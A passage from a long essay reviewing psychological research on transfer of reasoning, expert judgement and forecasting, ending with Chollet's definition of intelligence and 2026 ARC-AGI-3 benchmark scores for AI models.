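The students who memorised stories thought they were taking a test of recall. Those with and without the hint remembered the fortress story equally well, so memory does not explain the gap between 92 and 20 per cent. Ability to work out the parallel does not explain it either, because the hint said only that one of the stories might help, not which one or how. Most students without the hint had the knowledge they needed and could reason from it, but did not notice that it applied. When the 17 students in the last row got a hint, the share who had found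 the answer rose to 76 per cent.

The groups were small and everyone worked on the same puzzle, but the hint's effect is too large to be due to chance. Bauernschmidt later found it again in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

People do notice some parallels unaided. *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) reports that a new situation mostly reminds people of earlier ones that look similar, with similar characters and settings. A general and a surgeon have little in common on the surface. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe unprompted transfer as much rarer when the two problems come from different fields and look different.

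In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak found that a single story helped students little more when it came with a statement of the general principle or a diagram. Reading two such stories and describing how they were alike worked better. Many students then worked out the principle for themselves, and those who expressed it best were the most likely to solve the tumour problem. Gentner and colleagues found that people who compared two examples of a negotiation were also better at recalling cases from their own past with the same underlying structure.

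The missing hint matters a great deal for the claim that people reason well in unfamiliar fields. Someone who moves into a new field may already know an idea that would solve its main problem and be able to apply it, but no experimenter is there to tell them to think of it.

### Cards, stamps and permission

In 1966 the English psychologist Peter Wason introduced a test of logic that became one of the most studied in psychology. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and show D, K, 3 and 7. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to check the rule "If a card has D on one side, it has 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D alone or D and 3, and typically fewer than one in five get it right.

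Familiar content can make a reasoning problem much easier. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine being police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each of four cards showed either what a person was drinking or how old they were. Nearly three-quarters of the students correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, though none solved the version with letters and numbers.

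The students might have remembered cases of under-age drinking. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak tested this explanation in 1985 with a rule that only some people knew, under which a sealed envelope had to carry a more expensive stamp. Students in Hong Kong, who had lived with such a rule, did better than students in Michigan. But when the researchers explained why a post office might want the rule, the Michigan students did about as well as those in Hong Kong. Cheng and Holyoak then tested a rule with no familiar content, "If one is to take action A, then one must first satisfy precondition P". On this version 61 per cent chose correctly, compared with 19 per cent on a version with letters and numbers.

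They concluded that people reason with schemas, sets of rules for a common type of situation such as asking permission. Schemas are more general than remembered cases and less general than logic. Holyoak and Cheng (1995) describe the core of each schema as four if-then rules. The rules for permission are roughly that anyone who takes the action must meet the condition, anyone who does not take it need not meet the condition, anyone who meets the condition may take the action, and anyone who does not meet it must not. People who follow these rules will check the cards for whoever is taking the action and whoever fails the condition, which are also the logically correct cards.

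The schema and logic sometimes give different answers. Suppose that employees who work at the weekend get a day off during the week. People asked to check this rule as an employee look for someone who worked the weekend and got no day off. People asked to check it as the employer look for someone who took the day off without having worked the weekend, although that does not break the rule as stated. Holyoak and Cheng attribute such reversals to a change in which duty the reasoner cares about.

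Noveck and O'Brien (1996) questioned the evidence for schemas in *To What Extent Do Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas Affect Performance*. They pointed out that Cheng and Holyoak's abstract permission problem contained more detail than the standard task, so the wording may account for part of its advantage. Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak (1993), in *Evoking the Permission Schema*, examined two such details: whether the cards state outright that a condition is not met, and whether the instructions tell people to look for violations. Some evolutionary psychologists proposed that people have an inborn skill at catching cheats. But on all these accounts, people handle the same logical form well in some settings and badly in others, which one would not expect if they had a single method of reasoning that worked on any subject.

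Teaching them such a method was hard. In 1986 Cheng, Holyoak and two colleagues gave the card task to students before and after a one-semester logic course, and scores rose by only about three percentage points. But Stenning (1995), in *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching*, found significant transfer from other undergraduate logic courses to a range of verbal reasoning problems, and argued that the best way to teach logic depends on the student's aptitudes.

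### Statistics outside the classroom

The best evidence that people can learn a way of thinking and use it elsewhere comes from teaching statistics. In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, which says that large samples are more reliable than small ones, and then asked them about everyday situations. In one, a student must choose between a college that his friends have enjoyed for years and another that impressed him on a one-day visit. The visit is a small sample, so he should give it less weight than his friends' experience. Less than an hour of training improved people's answers, whether they learned the rule or worked through examples, and doing both helped most.

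People who have just had a lesson on samples may guess what the next questions are about. To avoid this problem, Fong and colleagues telephoned men taking an introductory statistics course, some near the start of the term and others near the end, for what they said was a survey of opinions about sport. One question asked why baseball's best newcomer usually does worse in his second year. A statistical answer is that an outstanding season usually owes something to luck, so a more ordinary one is likely to follow. The share who gave such an answer was 16 per cent near the start of the course and 37 per cent near the end, so most students still did not answer this question statistically. Both groups had chosen to take statistics, so interest in the subject cannot explain the difference, though weaker students may have dropped out by the end. The gain was less clear on some other questions.

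Some of the benefit also fades. In 1991 Fong and Nisbett taught people the rule using examples from either sport or ability tests. Immediately afterwards, people did equally well in both areas. Two weeks later they did better in the area they had trained in, but they still outperformed untrained people in the other area.

Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, studied much longer training. They tested graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry, some of them at the start of their studies and again two years later. The questions covered everyday statistics, if-then logic, and confounding, in which two possible causes occur together and people credit the wrong one. Latin's old reputation for sharpening the mind rested on this mistake. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved reasoning about statistics and confounding.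 Training in psychology, medicine and law improved if-then logic. Training in chemistry improved none of the three.

The chemistry students were also capable, two years older and taking the test for the second time, so these factors can't explain the gains in psychology. Lehman and colleagues attributed the differences to the rules each subject teaches. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with chance and several causes at once, whereas chemists can usually purify a sample and repeat a reaction. In 1990 Lehman and Nisbett found a similar pattern among undergraduates over four years. Social science students gained most in statistical reasoning, and natural science and humanities students gained in if-then logic.

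Lehman and colleagues took their results as support for a version of formal discipline, the nineteenth-century theory of mental exercise, and complained that psychologists had rejected the theory on little evidence. Their version is much narrower than the original. Students learned particular rules that apply to many subjects. If studying any difficult subject improved reasoning in general, chemistry would have helped too. The rules are themselves knowledge, like Judd's principle of refraction, but useful in far more places. A chess master who knows the law of large numbers can see that three good evenings at bridge are little evidence of a player's skill, but still has to learn bridge to know what to bid.

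### Nine kinds of distance

The experiments that used a telephone call about baseball and a story about a fortress both appear to test far transfer, but the test differs from the training in different ways. In a 2002 review, Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued against giving one figure for far transfer and described such differences along nine dimensions. Three concern what people learn and how researchers test it, and six concern the setting. The table applies these dimensions to the two experiments.

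| Dimension | Fortress story, no hint | Statistics course and telephone survey |
|---|---|---|
| What people learned | One solution to one problem | General principles |
| What researchers measured | Approach to the problem | Approach to the question |
| Demand on memory | Recall the story and see that it applies | Recall the principle and see that it applies |
| Subject | War, then medicine | Statistics, then baseball |
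| Place | Same session | Classroom, then home |
| Time between | Minutes | Up to weeks |
| Purpose | Two tasks in an experiment | Coursework, then an opinion survey |
| Company | Alone both times | A class, then one caller |
| Form | Written both times | Written, then spoken |

The fortress experiment tested transfer to a very different subject but kept almost everything else similar, and most students still failed without a hint. The course still had an effect on the survey, which was distant in time, place and purpose. One likely reason, shown in the first row of the table, is that students had spent a term applying general principles to many examples, which the 1983 experiments on comparing stories suggest is helpful. The table also shows that the hint removed most of the demand on memory, so people only had to carry out an idea that someone had pointed to.

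### The brain-training years

Another approach was to train basic mental capacities instead of teaching principles. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that exercising working memory raises fluid ability. People watched squares appear in different places on a screen while listening to letters. They had to signal whenever the current square's position or the current letter matched the one from two steps earlier, or from three or more steps earlier as they improved. They practised for about 25 minutes a day for 8 to 19 days. They then improved more than untrained people on tests of unfamiliar visual puzzles, and those who trained for longer improved more.

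If this were right, reasoning would carry over as strongly as possible, because a memory game with no useful content would make people better at almost everything. Companies soon began selling similar programs, which became a multibillion-dollar industry.

But the untrained group in the 2008 experiment had done nothing, so the trained group may have scored higher because they expected to improve or were more motivated. Thomas Redick and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second comparison group, which practised searching for shapes on a screen. The memory group improved greatly at the memory task but not on tests of fluid ability. Sala and colleagues list other replications that found no effect or a much smaller one than the early studies did.

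They also give a statistical reason to distrust the early results. Training studies typically had about 20 people in each group, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations (more than 13 IQ points) or larger. Detecting a more plausible effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people in each group. When a small study of a modest effect reaches significance, it has usually overestimated the effect by chance.

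*Does Far Transfer Exist* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled experiments on children and young adolescents and separated the results by type of control group. A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active one does some other engaging activity, which evens out excitement and expectations between it and the trained group. The table gives effects in standard deviations.

| Training and outcome | Against passive controls | Against active controls |
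|---|---|---|
| Music lessons, on other abilities and school subjects | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working-memory training, on other abilities and school subjects | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working-memory training, on other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

An effect of 0.25 standard deviations would move an average child to about the 60th percentile of the class, and an effect of 0.03 to the 51st. Near transfer barely depended on the comparison group, so active controls do not eliminate every effect. Chess lessons appeared to have an effect of 0.34, but only one of the chess studies had an active control group, and it found an effect of 0.10.

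Even the gain on other memory tasks may not mean a better memory. Sala and colleagues note that people may just learn tricks that work on similar tests. If their working memory had grown, they should also have done better at schoolwork and reasoning, which depend on it.

The later analysis by Sala and colleagues covered 332 samples and 21,968 people. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 at first, 0.04 when they kept only studies with active controls, and 0.00 when they also corrected for publication bias. In that last step, where their main test found no clear sign of an effect, they generally used whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero, which pulls the average towards their conclusion that there is no far transfer. But the average was already only 0.04 before that correction.

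A more important limit is that the analysis covers only gains straight after training, because few studies had tested people again later. Thorndike and Woodworth had acknowledged the same limit in 1901.

### The dispute over music

In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2021) challenged the results for music. They reanalysed the data from a 2020 meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet, which covered 54 studies and found an average effect of 0.18 overall and 0.06 against active controls. They objected that some of the control groups had trained on the skill being tested. In several studies, for example, children in the control group practised hearing and manipulating the sounds of words, and then both groups took a test of that skill. Music lessons could therefore improve the skill considerably and still show no advantage over the control group's training.

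When Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 comparisons of this kind, the average effect rose to 0.21. It was 0.23 after they also dropped a few outlying results and the studies that had not tested the children beforehand. In the 21 removed comparisons, the music groups did worse than the specially trained groups by 0.13, a difference that could be due to chance.

The criticism is fair, because a control activity that trains what the test measures is not a placebo. But Bigand and Tillmann's 0.21 and 0.23 include studies with passive controls, so they should be compared with the original 0.18, and the change is small. Once they had removed the unfair comparisons, they found no significant difference between studies with passive and active controls, but so few active studies were left that a real difference could easily go undetected. They call for new experiments with random assignment and fair control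 groups. They also conclude, against Sala and Gobet, that music training still shows a benefit. If they are right, the effect is small, about as large as that of many ordinary teaching methods, and we can infer little from it about whether music makes anyone a better reasoner at work.

### Eight hours and ten years

Sala and colleagues call the lack of far transfer an invariant of human cognition, though they add that their findings apply only to the programmes and people they examined. Most of the programmes were short, and the participants were ordinary children and adults recruited by researchers, because the analysis excluded people who had chosen the training themselves.

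The longest training in the 2008 experiment took about eight hours, while a school year has roughly a thousand hours of lessons. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's estimate of one to five IQ points for an extra year of schooling equals 0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations. If that gain built up evenly, eight hours of school would add less than 0.003 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.3 takes 175 people per group, and by the same statistical reasoning, detecting 0.003 would take more than a million per group. Experiments of this size therefore could not have detected the gain from the same amount of schooling. They did refute the claim that a few hours of the right exercise can achieve as much as years of education.

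Sala and colleagues argue that if years of school have only a small effect on general ability, a few weeks of training can hardly have a larger one. That is a good argument against brain training, but five IQ points per year of school would not be a small effect if the gains added up over ten years. Nobody knows whether they do, or how much of the gain is in separate skills, as the Scottish data suggested, rather than in general ability.

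The people forecasters have in mind when they say that humans reason well in new fields are also unlike the average participant. They are scientists, strategists and engineers with about twenty years of education, and their ability had much to do with how far they got. The closest group in these experiments is the graduate students Lehman and colleagues tested. Those students transferred what they had learned if their subject had taught them the rules the questions required.

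## 1992 to 2025: expert judgement where feedback is poor

By 1990 psychologists had reached opposite views of experts. Those who studied decisions found that professionals often judged badly, while those who studied chess masters and physicists found them far ahead of novices. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that each group was right about the fields it had chosen. Researchers on decisions had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, where experts judge people, while the others had mostly studied fields such as physics, where experts judge things that stay the same.

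Shanteau sorted occupations by how well their experts had performed in earlier studies, and looked for features of the work that distinguished occupations where experts did well from those where they did poorly. The table lists some of the features and occupations.

| | Experts did well | Experts did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| What they judge | Mostly things that stay the same | Mostly behaviour, which changes |
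| Predictability | Higher | Lower |
| Cases | Similar ones recur | Each is different |
| Feedback | Available | Mostly missing |
| Occupations | Livestock judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, accountants, chess masters | Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, admissions officers, intelligence analysts |

Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Auditors, for example, do well with figures such as unpaid invoices and less well at spotting fraud.

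Whether experts judge poorly depends on the standard. A clinician may judge better than a novice and still do worse than a simple formula. The second list also resembles the work forecasters have in mind when they say people cope well with little data. Intelligence analysts and judges work on cases that rarely repeat, and often never learn whether they were right.

### Two conditions for trusting a hunch

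Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in judgement, and Gary Klein had spent his studying skilled professionals such as fire commanders. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they reported that they had expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

Klein had found that fire commanders usually considered a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and used it if they foresaw no problems. Nurses caring for premature babies could often detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, although at first they could not explain how. Kahneman and Klein accepted Herbert Simon's explanation of such skill, which he drew from his work on chess: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition."

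If so, a hunch deserves trust only if the situation contains signs that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Someone picking stocks fails the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, buyers would already have moved the price. Firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding fail the second, because they have never faced such a fire. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One physician in the early twentieth century was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues without washing his hands.

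Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions for reliable judgement hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt no less certain.

When the available signs predict an outcome only weakly, formulas tend to beat people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and the rest showed no difference. One reason is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated how each of 29 clinicians weighed patients' test scores. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it copied,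 because it weighed the scores the same way every time.

But these conditions concern intuition. Someone with no stored patterns to recognise might still work out a good answer by thinking carefully, as forecasters who trust human reasoning expect. Political forecasting tests this better than an emergency does, because the experts have time to think.

### Twenty years of political forecasts

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics to predict events. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. For each question, the expert gave probabilities for three outcomes, such as a country's economy growing slowly, moderately or fast.

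The experts made about 28,000 predictions. According to the summary in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the predictions were on average slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same.

Tetlock also asked his experts about countries and subjects outside their specialities, where they did about as well as the specialists. Kahneman and Klein describe this as experts failing to beat untrained newspaper readers, but these readers were highly educated professionals. Berkeley undergraduates who answered the questions after reading short briefings did clearly worse than either group. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, says one of the main lessons of Tetlock's book is that experts are bad but others are worse. Some combination of ability and general political knowledge therefore helped, but specialist knowledge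 added little beyond that.

How people thought mattered more to their accuracy than what they specialised in. Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for those who explained events through one big idea, and "foxes" for those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best foxes' predictions explained 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7 per cent. Foxes predicted better on their own subject than on others, but hedgehogs predicted worse on theirs, particularly over the long term, perhaps because knowing more gave them more arguments for their big idea.

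Kahneman and Klein attributed the experts' poor forecasts to the task. They argued that long-term political forecasting "is simply impossible" because history depends too much on accidents, such as the sex of the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Tetlock's results do not support so strong a claim. Rules that extrapolated the past beat the experts, which could not have happened if nothing had been predictable, and more elaborate statistical models did better still. The experts missed some of the regularity that was there. Nobody had scored their forecasts before, so Tetlock's results also could not show how well people would forecast with feedback.

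### The superforecasters

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year forecasting tournament. University teams gave probabilities for hundreds of events, such as elections, wars and currency movements, and most questions could be settled within a year. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers, 57 per cent of whom had postgraduate training, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

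The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities someone gave and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores 0.18 if it happens (0.3² for "yes" plus 0.3² for "no") and 0.98 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.5.

After the first year, the project picked the top 2 per cent of its forecasters, 58 people out of about 2,800, and called them superforecasters. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner put the superforecasters' combined score at 0.25, against 0.37 for everyone else. On yes-or-no questions, someone who gave the right answer a 65 per cent chance every time would score 0.25, and someone who gave it 57 per cent would score 0.37.

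*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed accurate for the two years after they were selected, on hundreds of questions across many topics. They had been picked on past results, which reflect luck as well as skill, so one would expect them to slip back towards the average. By the end of the tournament they led ordinary forecasters by more than 60 per cent. About 30 per cent of superforecasters dropped out of the top group each year, so luck played some part.

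The project tested training and teamwork by randomly assigning volunteers. About an hour's training in probability, including how to start from the frequency of similar past events, improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent for the rest of the year. Teams were 23 per cent more accurate than people working alone. The effect of selection is harder to isolate because the project put all the superforecasters into elite teams. The superforecasters became about 50 per cent more accurate after joining, so their later lead came partly from the teams. Members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share news and ask one another questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

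Ability mattered too. Ordinary volunteers scored higher than about 70 per cent of the population on tests of intelligence and knowledge, and superforecasters higher than about 80 per cent. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 volunteers and found that individuals' skill was consistent over time. The better forecasters did well on reasoning tests, knew more about politics, spent longer on each question and revised their forecasts more often.

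It is less clear what the skill consists of. According to Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It*, the prevailing theory in 2015 was that it lay in overcoming bias, such as the pull of a vivid first impression. In 2021 Ville Satopää, Tetlock, Mellers and a colleague estimated that about half of the superforecasters' advantage came from less random variation in their judgements, and the rest from less bias and better use of information. Goldberg's formulas had also beaten the clinicians by being more consistent.

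The superforecasters are the strongest evidence for a general skill at judgement. They did well on unrelated subjects year after year, and an hour's lesson helped people with questions its writers had never seen. Brain training, by contrast, improved little beyond the training task. The lesson resembles the statistics courses that Fong and Nisbett tested, which taught a few widely applicable rules.

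Superforecasters still needed knowledge. They typically started a question as amateurs and then read a great deal, quickly and with some idea of what to look for. For example, Bill Flack, a retired employee of the US Department of Agriculture, had to estimate the chance that scientists would find raised levels of polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He began by reading about how quickly polonium decays and whether a test could still detect it years after a death. This approach worked because someone had already published what the forecasters needed. In a field with little data, such as one only a few years old, the same reading may turn up nothing relevant, and there may be no similar past events to count.

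The tournament also gave forecasters the feedback Kahneman and Klein asked for, by scoring them within months. Tetlock's earlier experts had done little better than chance on events about five years away. Nobody has yet scored superforecasters on enough distant events to know whether they do better, which matters for their forecasts about AI.

The well-known claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who could read classified reports comes from comparing the project's best pooled forecast with a market in which analysts traded on the same questions. The pooling gave more weight to good forecasters and pushed the average towards 0 or 100 per cent, so part of the gap came from the pooling method rather than the forecasters. However, Atanasov (2023) reports that the skill of a crowd's members may affect its accuracy more than the method of collecting or combining their forecasts.

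### Scientists who change subject

Forecasters can look up most of what they need for a question in an evening. Researchers who move into a new field need to know much more, and the evidence on how well they do seems mixed at first.

Ryan Hill and colleagues measured such moves in "The pivot penalty in research", which *Nature* published in 2025. Across millions of papers, they compared the journals a scientist cited in a new paper with those the scientist had cited before, and they made a similar comparison for patents. The further people moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had. Among papers from 2020, about 7 per cent of those that stayed closest to the scientist's earlier work were in the most cited 5 per cent of their field and year, compared with about 2 per cent of those that moved furthest. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades.

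The scientists who change subject may be the ones who were already struggling. To account for this, Hill and colleagues looked at people pushed to change by outside events, such as researchers who had built on a paper that was later retracted. They showed a penalty too. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), by an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version, raises other explanations, such as rewards that take longer to arrive and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also questions measuring distance by journals instead of fields. Citations are an imperfect measure too, because newcomers have fewer colleagues in the field to cite them. Still, such a large and widespread penalty is hard to reconcile with the idea that good researchers reason equally well in any field.

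*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) found that outsiders did better in contests to solve scientific problems. The company InnoCentive posted 166 problems that the laboratories of 26 firms had mostly tried and failed to solve, with prizes averaging about $30,000. Anyone could enter, and the firms judged solutions without knowing who had sent them. They accepted solutions to 49 of the problems. Entrants rated how far each problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it), and the odds of winning rose by about 3 per cent with each step away.

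The effect is small and rests on 39 winners who answered the survey. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams, it was no longer statistically significant. The average rating was only 2.9, so entrants on average thought they were working fairly close to their own field.

Nearly three-quarters of the winners built on solutions that they or others had already developed. In one case, a firm could not work out the significance of a tissue abnormality that its researchers had seen in a study. A protein crystallographer who did not normally work on toxicology solved the problem with methods that were common in her own field but that the toxicologists did not know. Such connections are easy to miss. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, most students failed to see that a story about a fortress would help them solve a problem about a tumour. A contest shows the problem to so many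 people that a few are likely to notice the connection.

Outsiders as a group can do better than a specialist even when the average outsider does worse. Suppose a specialist has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem and each outsider has a 2 per cent chance. If a hundred outsiders try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 per cent. Hill and colleagues would count all hundred attempts and find a heavy penalty for distance, but the firm needs only one attempt to succeed.

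Jeppesen and Lakhani found that each outsider's entry was more likely to win, which the number of outsiders alone would not explain. Selection probably does. On average about 240 people opened each problem and ten sent in a solution, so outsiders with nothing to offer mostly did not enter. The firms' own specialists had also already tried the usual methods, so the remaining problems were ones that specialist knowledge had failed to solve. A scientist who changes field has neither advantage, because they commit years to the move before finding out whether their old methods apply, and many of the problems they meet are ones that specialists can solve.

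The contests also depended on each firm writing down what a solution must achieve before it saw any entries, which let it find the crystallographer's answer among the failures. Without that test, a firm with answers from a hundred outsiders would have had about two right ones and no way to identify them. The conceptual parts of alignment research are closer to that situation, because researchers disagree about what a right answer would look like.

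## 2007 to 2026: people and machines facing a task new to them

A scientist who changes fields brings years of training to the new one. To see what people can do with less training, researchers have compared toddlers with apes and invented new games.

In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues reported how 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans did on the same tests. Some tests were physical, such as finding hidden food, comparing amounts or using a tool. The others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning from a demonstration. On the physical tests the children and the chimpanzees got about 68 per cent right and the orangutans about 59. On the social tests the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes roughly 35.

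The gap was widest in learning from others. When an experimenter got food out of a tube by a method that was hard to discover alone, most children copied the method and most apes did not. The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that only the apes had a tester of another species. Humans also ran the physical tests, where the chimpanzees kept up, but the tester's species probably matters more when the task depends on understanding the tester. With that caveat, the results suggest that small children are no better than chimpanzees at solving physical problems but far better at learning what someone else knows.

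### Stranded explorers

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich builds on this finding in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people live in so many environments because they inherit techniques from earlier generations that a clever individual could not work out alone. His evidence includes explorers who lost their supplies. John Franklin's expedition of 129 men left England in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped their two ships near King William Island for nineteen months, and all the men died. The Netsilik Inuit had long lived in the region by hunting seals at breathing holes in the ice and building snow houses.

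In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills were starving in the Australian interior and ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate. They probably skipped preparation steps that protect against an enzyme in the fern that destroys vitamin B1. Although they ate plenty of it, they grew weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

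Franklin's men are a harsh test of human reasoning, though. About a hundred of them, many already sick, came ashore together on a coast with so little game that Inuit seldom hunted there, so local knowledge might not have saved them either. Henrich also chose disasters, which leaves out explorers who coped unaided. The psychologist Steven Pinker puts more weight on the reasoning behind traditional techniques. In *Rationality* (2021) he describes San hunters in the Kalahari who infer an animal's species and condition from faint tracks and argue over the evidence. But those hunters have tracked the same kinds of animals since childhood. Burke and Wills were newcomers, and like the chemists planning Soviet farming, they could not make up for what they did not know.

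### A video game without its familiar cues

In a 2018 study, Rachit Dubey and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much knowledge people bring to a task that seems new. They built a simple video game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids dangers, fetches a key and reaches a door. They recruited players online and told them the controls but nothing about the goal. For other players, they redrew the game to remove one kind of familiar cue at a time, keeping the rules the same.

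| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Pictures replaced by plain blocks of colour | 4.3 minutes |
| Nothing shows which surfaces a player can stand on or climb | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, with dangers drawn as treats | 6.1 minutes |
| Things of the same kind no longer look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| All the main cues hidden together | About 20 minutes |

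People who had never played the original game finished it in under two minutes. Without its familiar visual cues, the game took about eleven times as long, so most of the players' speed came from what they already knew. The most general knowledge helped most. Players lost more time when similar things no longer looked alike than when they could not recognise a ladder or a key.

The study also compared people with a learning program that started with no knowledge. On a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 actions with familiar pictures and 6,500 without them. The program needed about four million either way. Hiding the familiar pictures halved the human advantage, but the program still needed about 600 times as many actions as people did. Some of that remaining advantage may be a better ability to learn, but some must be knowledge that the researchers did not hide, such as that a screen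 shows separate things in a space, that the player controls one of them and that games have goals. The program even had to learn to make sense of the picture.

### Chollet's definition

Comparisons of learning speed therefore have to allow for what each learner knew at the start. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, built this into a definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). For him, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given three things. Priors are the relevant information it had beforehand, and experience is the relevant information it gets from the task. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that its training examples do not already contain. Leaving out weights for how much each task matters, the score for a task that the system learns is:

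generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Intelligence is the average of these scores over all the tasks.

Suppose two players reach the same skill at a game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first starts with 90 units of relevant knowledge and needs 10 units of experience. The second starts with 10 and needs 90. Both score 0.5 ÷ 100, or 0.005, although the first would seem a far quicker learner to someone timing them. A third player who starts with 10 units of knowledge and needs 40 of experience scores 0.5 ÷ 50, or 0.01, twice as much as either.

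Nobody can calculate real scores this way. Generalisation difficulty depends on the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and no general method can find that program. Nobody knows how much of a person's knowledge bears on a game, either. So Chollet designed tests that need only knowledge everyone has. He took his list of such knowledge from psychologists, who call it core knowledge and think people have it from infancy. It includes the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things pursue goals, and that space has a simple geometry. In each puzzle of his first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, a person sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

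### Games without instructions

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released the third version of the test in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test has 135 small games. At each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and chooses an action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also required each game to differ from the others, and checked that random play would almost never complete a level.

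The paper argues that we should expect machines to do badly because reasoning models work only where they already know the field and an exact check can grade their answers, while human reasoning is "*not* bound by domain knowledge". That claim about human reasoning is the forecasters' assumption, stated plainly, and the experiments on experts count against it. A test that requires only core knowledge cannot support it either, because every human player has that knowledge.

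The score measures how many actions a player needs compared with people who saw the same game for the first time. Thinking does not count as an action. For each level, the scorers divide the human number by the machine's number and square the result. If people needed 10 actions and a model needed 100, the model gets (10 ÷ 100)², or 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so the fifth level has five times the weight of the first. In this invented five-level game, the model finishes four levels:

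| Level | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2/15 | 8.5% |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3/15 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4/15 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |

The game score is about 27 per cent. A player who matched the human numbers on the same four levels would get 67 per cent. The full test score is the average over all the games, so a low score can mean that a model solved little or that it solved a lot inefficiently.

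### From below 1 per cent to 100

In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models on ARC-AGI-3, with 0.5 per cent. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent. The scores below come from *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and, for the standard setup since October, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
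|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
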